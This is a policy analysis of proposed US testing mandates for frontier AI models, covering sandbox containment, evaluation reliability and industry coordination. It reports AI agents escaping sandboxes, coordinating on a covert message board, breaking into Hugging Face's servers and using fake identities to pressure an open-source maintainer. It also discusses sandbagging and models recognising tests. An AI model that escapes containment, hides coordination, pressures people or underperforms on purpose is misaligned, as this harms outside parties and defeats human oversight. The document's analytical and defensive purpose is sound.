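An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the framework. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the parts overriding state law and suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints. Hashim prefers the draft to the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research, but considers the draft weaker overall.

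The July FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, defined by numerical thresholds much like those in Anthropic's draft. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary could renew the final order only by making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. Federal officials could not restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. This avoids delaying ordinary releases, but someone has to recognise the danger before the secretary can act. A licensed evaluator that did so would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary.

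MONITOR would bar developers from releasing an advanced model until the regulator approved it, so doubt or disagreement would keep the model off the market. SAFE would require models to meet government safety standards and let the commerce secretary block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is stricter than a reporting duty but weaker than a licence. A developer could not release an advanced model without taking part in the testing programme, but the model would not need a good result.

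In September 2026, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Commerce Committee chair, Ted Cruz, came close to a separate agreement with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their bill would have created a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill would also have let the government block certain unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the senators were discussing whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

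The negotiators had not settled who would run the tests. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), and Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement on the bill. The same day Cruz blocked another bill, which would have required access to new models 45 days before release, in place of the executive order's voluntary window of "up to" 30 days.

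The proposals also differ on whether they would override state laws. The Great American AI Act draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. OpenAI's proposal would also override state laws on frontier safety. Khan warns that Congress could cancel the state laws at once while CAISI might need years to build its tests, leaving developers subject to neither in the meantime. None of the three bills under consideration in December would override stronger state laws, a considerable change from six months earlier.

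### When the evaluator runs out of time

A rule that requires testing before release needs a provision for late tests. OpenAI's blueprint would set a legal deadline for CAISI to finish testing. If CAISI missed it for any reason, including a shortage of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. For example, if three companies submitted models in the same month and CAISI could test only two by the deadline, the third company could release its model without the official evaluation, even if the model was dangerous.

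Khan considers this a central weakness, because the requirement would be least effective when the agency was busiest. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead of letting the developer go ahead automatically. The Great American AI Act draft implied a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI. Running the tests is fairly cheap, but it is expensive to hire experts away from companies that pay far more and to build classified computing facilities.

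Anthropic's framework puts more of the risk on the developer. The agency could find a violation if the evaluator had too little time for a sound evaluation. This would give the developer, which decides when to hand over the model, a reason to do so early. But the framework does not define "sufficient time", and the developer can release the model before the review is finished, so the penalty would usually come after people had started using it.

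Under a licensing system such as MONITOR's, a late evaluation would normally mean a late release. That is safer for the public, but an understaffed office could accidentally hold up a whole industry. A fixed testing period that starts when the developer supplies everything the evaluator needs, with one extension if the early results are worrying, would avoid the worst delays and the worst risks to the public. It would work only if Congress also paid for enough evaluators to meet the deadline.

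### Is release the wrong trigger?

In January 2025 METR argued that AI models could be dangerous before their developers released them. Someone could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or the model could act against its developer's wishes while in use inside the company. A test just before release comes too late to prevent any of these, so METR wanted developers to test earlier and be more open about what they were building.

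In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, cited models that had escaped human oversight and asked Congress to require more examination before deployment "both internally and externally". They also complained that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents involving unreleased models. In November, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. A mandate tied to release would not cover models kept internal.

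A mandate that requires a long test before release but none before internal use could even make the problem worse. It gives a developer a reason to delay releasing its strongest model, since the developer can still use it internally to write code and help train the next one.

Regulators can see when a model is released, but the start of internal use is harder to define, because a model in training passes through many versions and researchers have to run it to test it. Requiring permission for every run would obstruct the safety work the rule is meant to promote, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company was complying. A more practical threshold is when staff first use the model for ordinary work, outside its tests. Anthropic held a 24-hour review before widespread internal use of Mythos Preview, which shows that a developer can recognise this point and pause there, although a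 day is very little time for an outside evaluator.

Of the proposals, only SAFE is reported to require a test before internal use. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to forbid fully automated AI research. The others mostly rely on periodic checks inside the company. Anthropic's six-monthly reports would cover internal models that are "substantially riskier" than the ones it sells, and OpenAI wants certified assessors to examine highly capable internal deployments periodically. The Great American AI Act draft would have required confidential reports on the catastrophic risks of internal use, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could stop internal use once the danger was imminent.

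Under periodic reporting, a company can go months without telling anyone outside about a new model. A short test of containment and dangerous abilities before internal use, followed by a full test before release, would fill most of that gap without burdening developers too much. The first test should focus on whether the model might escape or sabotage its developer's work, since safeguards against malicious customers matter much less at that stage.

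### The case against a mandate

Critics have long feared that safety rules will protect the largest companies from competition. Testing has fixed costs, which a company with thousands of employees can absorb more easily than a newcomer. The big developers also have expertise the regulator lacks, so they will help write the tests. Two of them have already proposed the laws. Khan describes OpenAI's audits and evaluations as a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it is about to join the frontier.

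High thresholds would address much of this. A company that spends $1 billion a year on research could pay for a $10 million testing programme with 1 per cent of its budget, while a small firm building products on another company's model would be exempt. The cost of computing already keeps most newcomers out. Thresholds don't prevent delays while developers wait for testing, or tests designed around the way incumbents build their models. Public funding for evaluators and published test methods would help with both.

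Open-weight models are harder to accommodate. Anthropic's framework would consider a model's active safeguards when judging its risk. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests and ban abusive users, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. The same model might therefore pass if a company sells access to it but fail if the company publishes the weights. In practice the mandate could forbid the most capable open-weight models, which let universities study AI systems directly and businesses use them without depending on a few suppliers. Khan adds that the lack of monitoring after release would in effect exempt open-weight models from incident reporting.

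Supporters of a mandate can reply that a release nobody can undo deserves more testing beforehand, and that the test would measure a real difference in risk. Which open-weight models a mandate would cover depends largely on its compute threshold. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024, with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above Anthropic's threshold and well below the FRONTIER Act's. The FRONTIER Act also counts a model's help with a weapon only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available", so an open-weight model that adds nothing new would not fail on that ground. This standard is sensible, but each dangerous release makes the next one look less important, because the same help will already be available elsewhere.

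Delay also has drawbacks for safety. A model that can break into a hospital network can also help the hospital find the flaw first, but defenders can't use it while they wait for its release. Developers also learn from releasing systems gradually and correcting what goes wrong, which is why OpenAI wants its rules to protect "iterative deployment". A mandate can reduce these drawbacks, though not eliminate them, by letting evaluators start during training, exempting minor updates and allowing an early release to vetted defenders. If a model turns out to be harmless, the wait will have had no benefit. The case for waiting depends on the rare model for which a month's delay prevents irreversible harm. Congress also risks delaying regulation, because most of SAFE's measures would start only after 18 months, during which developers will release several generations of models.

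Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a more fundamental objection in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that safety depends on the context in which a model is used. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, because the difference depends on who sends the email and what they attach. A sandbox test lacks that information too. On this view, governments would do better to strengthen defences against attackers, such as email filters, software updates and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which work whichever model an attacker uses, including models that no regulator has tested.

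This objection is persuasive for everyday misuse, where the same ability has many harmless uses. It is less persuasive for a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, because defences against biological attack are far from complete. Anthropic, which proposes investing in such defences alongside its testing rules, notes that the most important ones take years to build. The objection is weakest when nobody intends the harm. If a model breaks out of its test environment and attacks another company's computers, as several did in 2026, the developer needs to examine the model's own tendencies, because there is no malicious user to stop.

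## Can a sandbox contain a capable system, and can its tests be trusted?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. A law that made every frontier developer run similar tests without setting a containment standard could cause more intrusions of this kind. Mandatory testing is also useful only if the results are reliable, and there is now good evidence that some models can tell a test from real use.

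### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test whose 898 tasks measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. It had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but it relied on one internal service for software packages, and the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in that service. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

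According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble had started during training about two months earlier, when an agent left a note on 12 May asking other agents for a missing file. More notes followed and became a message board, although OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. On 26 May an agent reached the internet for the first time. An internal team saw signs of both problems in late May, but when the agents caused an outage on 4 July, the leaders who responded did not know the message board existed. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found, rebuilt the service by 8 July and resumed testing, but agents reached the internet again the same day.

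The agents were trying to find answers to the test. Over the weekend of 11 July they ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers, eventually reaching dozens of them. They took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging system. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports tens of thousands of automated actions. The agents also used four accounts on other online services.

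Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, 54 days after the first unintended internet access, and the company linked it to the intrusion the next day. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reported that staff missed the models' collusion for weeks. OpenAI later said that some staff did notice and the testing continued anyway, which is arguably worse. Earlier runs also affected later ones. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes another internal model that gained administrator access by using material that previous agents had left behind.

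Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators wondered whether developers were publicising such incidents to show off their products. That seems unlikely here, because the victim went public first and OpenAI then had to admit that it had missed the warning signs.

The design of the test contributed to the intrusion. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents already had the answer the test asked for but wrongly believed that the grading required more, so the intrusion did not raise their scores. Some agents read the message board and refused to join in. A testing standard could lower the risk with fairly little extra work by requiring testers to check that each task has a solution and to give agents an acceptable way to stop. Some risk would remain, because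 testers need tasks at the edge of what is possible in order to find a model's limits.

OpenAI locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on the models it was preparing for release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company also paused any internal work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, that did not meet stricter isolation rules. If a monitor now raises a severe alert, staff should stop the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

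Before the incident, OpenAI had software that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not use it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI made it after studying what the agents had done. Even so, it suggests that the biggest mistake was not monitoring the most dangerous tests.

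### Other tests that reached outsiders

A week after OpenAI's announcement, UK AISI discovered an incident of its own. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of cybersecurity challenges with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, targeting real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but it conceded that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

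None of these agents had escaped, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. The activity began on 25 July. A general security alert exposed it on 28 July, and staff shut down every run within an hour. They responded far faster than OpenAI had, but nobody had been watching the runs as they happened. UK AISI publishes its own sandboxing toolkit, so inexperience does not explain the mistake. The institute says it had once judged the risk of open internet access acceptable and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It now requires testers to justify internet access each time and is introducing monitoring during runs.

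Irregular, a private company that tests models for several developers, made a more basic error. Some of its simulated networks were connected to the real internet, according to *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026). In August OpenAI disclosed two more escapes, in one of which the agent broke into a real website, according to *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026). Fortune (2026) adds that the research model behind the Hugging Face intrusion had left its sandbox in other tests without entering another company's systems, and that Anthropic's Mythos had once escaped and gained internet access to send an email.

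A stronger sandbox would have done little for UK AISI, because the institute had left the connection open on purpose. Monitoring each run, with someone ready to stop it, would have helped both the institute and OpenAI. A mandate should require such monitoring and make developers report containment failures. By contrast, an American bill introduced by two members of Congress on 23 July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would exempt some of these failures. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that developers would have to disclose certain loss-of-control events only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The sponsors cited the Hugging Face intrusion as an example of the danger when they introduced the bill, but the bill would not have required OpenAI to report it because it happened during structured testing.

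Testers can also use AI models to look for flaws in the sandbox itself. UK AISI had several frontier models search a copy of its own research platform for weaknesses, and they found a previously unknown one that let attackers impersonate other users. A rule could require a developer to attack its sandbox in this way before putting a new model inside. But the developer can only use models it already has, and the new one may find flaws that they missed, even in a sandbox that has been tested, as OpenAI's had been.

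### Isolation against realism

Cutting a test off from every outside network would prevent most of these incidents. But customers use agents to search the web, install software and write to people. An agent that can do none of this in a test may seem less capable, or better behaved, than it would be in real use. Testers can simulate the missing parts of the internet, but a simulation has gaps, and a model may detect them.

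Sandboxes can also reveal more than their builders intend. In April 2026 UK AISI described an experiment in which it put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research there.

Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test evaluation awareness. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured it with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Models were asked how likely each one was to come from a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one random test and one random real conversation, it would give the test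 the higher probability 83 per cent of the time. Humans scored 0.92. Because the researchers asked the models directly, the result does not show how often models consider the question unprompted. Today's models are also much stronger than those in the study. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

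There is evidence that recognising a test can change how a model behaves. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that training OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as lying to users or secretly breaking rules, reduced the rate of these actions from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent across the tests. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this belief made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests. Similarly, in 2025 Anthropic suppressed the internal signals that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to represent being tested, and the model misbehaved more in some cases.

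A model can also mistake real people for part of a test, and if it attacks them, it does the same harm as a model that knows they are real. UK AISI cannot say to what extent the agent with the fake identities believed it was in a fictional scenario.

Even when a model does not recognise that it is being tested, the set-up can greatly change the result. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI wrote a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. The rate fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases when OpenAI added the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT. A test of the bare model would therefore badly overstate the risk from ChatGPT. The bare model is the right one to test when the concern is someone stealing the weights or downloading an open-weight model.

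### Scores that are too low or too high

A model might also score badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. This would matter a great deal under a mandate, because a low score on dangerous abilities would allow a system to be released. In late 2025 UK AISI published an "auditing game" that tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging. One team prepared five models, some of them trained to underperform under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Studying the models' answers failed because the sandbagging models imitated weaker models convincingly.

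Extra training worked better, and after training on a single correct example of the task, the sandbagging models consistently showed their full ability. The same training sometimes raised honest models' scores too, so it is a poor way to detect sandbagging, but a regulator mostly needs to know what a model can do. This is a practical reason to give evaluators enough access to train a copy of the candidate system, not only to question it. The experiment used models that people had trained to underperform, and a model that learned to do so by itself might be harder to correct.

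Scores can be too high as well. In July 2026 UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that finds the answer online has not shown that it can do the task, although finding a forbidden route to the answer may reveal a different dangerous ability. The institute also found that agents scored higher when allowed more computation, so a model that fails a task in testing might succeed if a criminal lets it use more. A score means little unless the tester states how much computation was allowed and someone has read the transcripts to check for cheating.

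### What good tests have found

Despite these problems, tests have produced very useful results, mostly about abilities. The most striking recent one comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that UK AISI spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. UK AISI's earlier networks contained a weak path for models to find, but this one had stronger defences and no planted way in. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

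*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. With 12 successes in 12 runs, we can be 95 per cent confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate under those conditions is at least 78 per cent.

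The test conditions favoured the model. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and the network had no security team to respond to an attack. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, so the perfect score may overstate how well they would have done without it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reasonably concludes that the result does not show that someone with the public version could break into a real company.

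It does show how fast models are improving. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Less than eight months later, a model beat a much harder network every time. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said they had expected the harder network to hold "for a lot longer". Once every new model beats a test, the test can no longer show which model is more dangerous, and replacing this one could take months. Some tests still include challenges that models can't solve. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 per cent of the "hard" challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the "elite" tier.

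UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, shortly before OpenAI released the model. The institute published its independent findings on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. OpenAI had already given the model its highest rating for cyber risk, "Critical", and relied on safeguards to make it fit for release.

Tests of safeguards have been useful too. Earlier in the year, UK AISI took six hours to develop a single jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request the institute tried, The Decoder reports. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked. A mandate would need to leave time for retesting after the developer has fixed the problems found in the first test.

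### What 1,000 clean runs prove

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each run, and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 runs without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3 in 1,000, or 0.3 per cent. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A rate within that limit could still mean up to 3,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure.

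Failure rates in this range do occur. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI recorded 34 serious flags in 54,218 simulated tasks with that model, or about 0.06 per cent. A test of 1,000 runs would miss behaviour that rare about half the time.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were sharing discoveries between runs, and a thousand runs that influence one another provide less information than a thousand independent ones.

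The test cases must also resemble real use. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes an outside firm's test of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The firm checked whether hidden instructions could hijack the agent in 72 scenarios, ran each one ten times and recorded no successful attacks. Treating these as 720 independent runs gives an upper bound of 0.4 per cent on the attack success rate. If repeats of the same scenario add almost no information, the bound is closer to 3/72, or 4 per cent. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a new attack that worked roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the time, on a small sample. The firm's figure could be accurate for its 72 scenarios, but attackers can look for others that it did not test.

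Evaluation awareness breaks the bound in a way that more runs cannot repair. Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, but fails at rate p whenever it believes the situation is real. The failure rate during testing is then only (1 − r)p, and the upper bound on p rises to:

3 / ((1 − r)n)

Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests, 1,000 runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 3 per cent in real use, or 30,000 failures in a million uses. If it recognises every test, adding more runs cannot put any limit on that rate. The tester also does not know what share of tests the model recognises, because it can recognise a test without mentioning it.

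METR's October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

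Developers who argue that a model is safe because its abilities are limited have to make that case again for every stronger model, and at some point it will no longer hold. They would then have to show that the model behaves well even when it could do great harm, and evaluation awareness makes that kind of claim the hardest to test.

### What a pass and a fail justify

A failed test is usually stronger evidence than a passed one. If a model breaks into a network once, it can do so under those conditions, even if later runs are clean. Before anyone acts on a fail, someone should read the transcripts to rule out a setup error or a copied answer. If the result stands, it justifies holding back the system until the developer has made changes and retested it. It rarely justifies a permanent ban, because the developer may be able to add better safeguards, though safeguards help much less with an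 open-weight model.

A finding that a model lacks dangerous abilities deserves some trust if the testers trained the model on the tasks, gave it ample computing power and still found that it could not do them. This finding supports releasing the tested version with the tools it had during testing, until better tools or techniques for drawing out its abilities appear. A finding that a model behaves safely supports less. If the model may recognise tests, the finding is a reason to begin with a limited release that the developer monitors closely and can reverse, but it is not enough to justify publishing the weights of a model that could do serious harm.

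## Why would rivals agree to test, and would competition law let them?

A developer that finds a serious fault and holds its system back loses time to its rivals, including any that never looked for faults. This is a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all of them took care, but each expects to gain by taking less care than the others. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that the usual incentives for safety are weak in the AI industry because customers can't judge how safe a complex system is, much of the harm falls on people who never bought it, and a large enough accident would cost more than the company could pay. Drug companies also want to be first to market, but regulation and lawsuits make an unsafe drug expensive for its maker.

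### A race with one winner

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already modelled the problem in *Racing to the Precipice*, which they first circulated in 2013. In their model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has some level of ability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's system is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

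Suppose that two teams know each other's abilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. The follower gains from doing so whenever s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which means whenever s is greater than Δ/e. The highest safety level the leader can choose without losing the race is therefore:

s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1

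With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If e falls to 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 50 per cent. More competitors raise the risk because they shrink the typical lead. If abilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, going from two teams to five cuts the average lead from 1/3 to 1/6 and, under complete enmity, raises the average chance of disaster from 67 to 83 per cent.

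Armstrong and his co-authors also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's abilities. A team that knows it is close behind the leader can see that a small cut in safety could win it the race. A testing mandate could therefore add to the danger, because tests measure ability. Rivals can test released models themselves, so this concern applies mostly to results for unreleased models. That is a reason to give those results to a regulator before publishing them.

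These numbers depend on the assumptions that the race has a single finish line and that a disaster would ruin everyone. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may instead be a continuing contest to stay ahead, with no finish line. Companies that expect to deal with each other again have more reason to cooperate.

### A game between two developers

A simpler game between two developers, A and B, shows why. Each is about to release a system. "Testing" here means running rigorous tests and holding the system back if it fails. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, in arbitrary units.

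| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A skips** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests, A gets 5 by skipping and 3 by testing. If B skips, A gets 1 by skipping and 0 by testing. Skipping is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both skip and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had tested.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate. Four correspond to payoffs in this table: companies gain more from cooperating together (the 3s), lose less by cooperating alone (the 0s), gain less by cheating alone (the 5s), and do worse when everyone cheats (the 1s). The fifth is trust. With these payoffs, trust doesn't help, because A should skip testing even if it is certain that B will test. If a lone skipper got only 2, A should test whenever it thought B was more likely than not to test.

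A law can change the payoffs directly. If skipping the tests carried an expected penalty of more than 2, each company would do better to test regardless of what its rival did, so neither would need to trust the other.

Without a law, repetition can do some of the same work. Suppose the companies play the game with every new generation of models, and each tests until the other cheats, then skips for ever. Let d be the discount factor, meaning how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now. It is lower for impatient companies and for those that doubt there will be a next round. A company that always tests gets 3 in every round, while a cheat gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round. Testing holds if:

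3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d), which gives d ≥ 0.5

That condition is fairly easy to meet, but it assumes that the rival notices the cheating after one round. If the cheat collects 5 for k rounds before anyone finds out, the condition becomes:

dᵏ ≥ 0.5

For k = 3, d must be at least about 0.79. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30 per cent chance in each round that the contest will end, so that d is at most 0.7. It would keep an agreement if cheating was detected after one round, but not if detection took two, because 0.7² is 0.49. An agreement without good ways to detect cheating could therefore fail even between companies that would both prefer to keep it.

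Skipping tests permanently is also a bad punishment in practice. One false accusation would end testing for good, and the public would bear much of the risk. An agreement would need milder penalties, such as fines, but these only deter companies that are more patient.

### Where the game misleads

The repeated-game argument depends on a cheated company being able to respond in the next round. If one lead were decisive, for example because a company's AI improved itself too quickly for anyone to catch up, there would be no next round. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make the contest more like a single game. An agreement among companies would then be weakest when the systems were most dangerous.

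An accident that hurts every company has the opposite effect. Suppose each untested release lowers every company's expected payoff by x, perhaps because an accident would make customers lose trust or governments pass harsh laws. The payoff for being the only company to skip testing then falls from 5 to 5 − x. If x is more than 2, testing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. A one-in-ten chance of an accident that lowers each company's payoff by more than 20 would be enough. However, the risk influences only companies that recognise it, and a company that trusts its own safeguards too much will underestimate it.

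The payoff of 5 for skipping may also be too high. Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate advantage for whoever is first, but acknowledge that later entrants often do better. Ordinary tests are also quick. UK AISI spent only four days testing GPT-6.2 Astra. This may be why frontier developers already test without a law requiring it. The temptation to release anyway is much stronger when a system fails and fixing it would take months, so an agreement to run tests is easier to sustain than an agreement to act on the results.

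Finally, the table doesn't include a payoff for the public. Two companies could keep an agreement for years and be satisfied with it, even if it required far less testing than everyone else would want.

### Conditional promises

Developers' policies show the same reluctance to be careful alone. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote into its safety policy that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because its own contribution to the total risk would then be small. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved a similar right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, separating what it would do alone from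 what it thought the whole industry should do.

These clauses let a company relax a promise if others ignore it, which makes the promise less risky and may lead the company to promise more. But the least careful developer can then lower everyone's standards, and each company decides for itself whether a rival's conduct justifies relaxing its own promise.

In June 2026 Anthropic made the opposite kind of conditional offer. It expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, in a way it could verify. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its internal code, and that it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a global pause. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026)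 contrasts this offer with a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which asked all developers to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no developer paused.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 people working at frontier AI companies warned that automated AI research could advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for deliberate pacing, but did not ask for a pause. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the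 government got involved.

On 12 September the heads of the largest developers went further and agreed that companies must pace the development of frontier models (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Dario Amodei argued for this in an essay that morning, and an hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed later that day, though Hassabis said the details still needed work.

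These endorsements are weak evidence of what the companies will do. Agreeing in public required almost nothing of them, and none of the four named a model that it would delay. Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, which leaves little room if the lead is short. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their statements were an attempt to capture the regulator.

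The one concrete commitment came from Anthropic, which promised, without waiting for other companies, to give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, with offices, badges and company laptops. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. It is a sensible first step because a company that acts alone gives up much less by admitting evaluators than by stopping its model releases.

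### Joint standards and joint delay

Even companies that want to cooperate need to be careful not to break competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing, "per se", without considering any justification. Felstead explains that agreements to limit output can fall into this category, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

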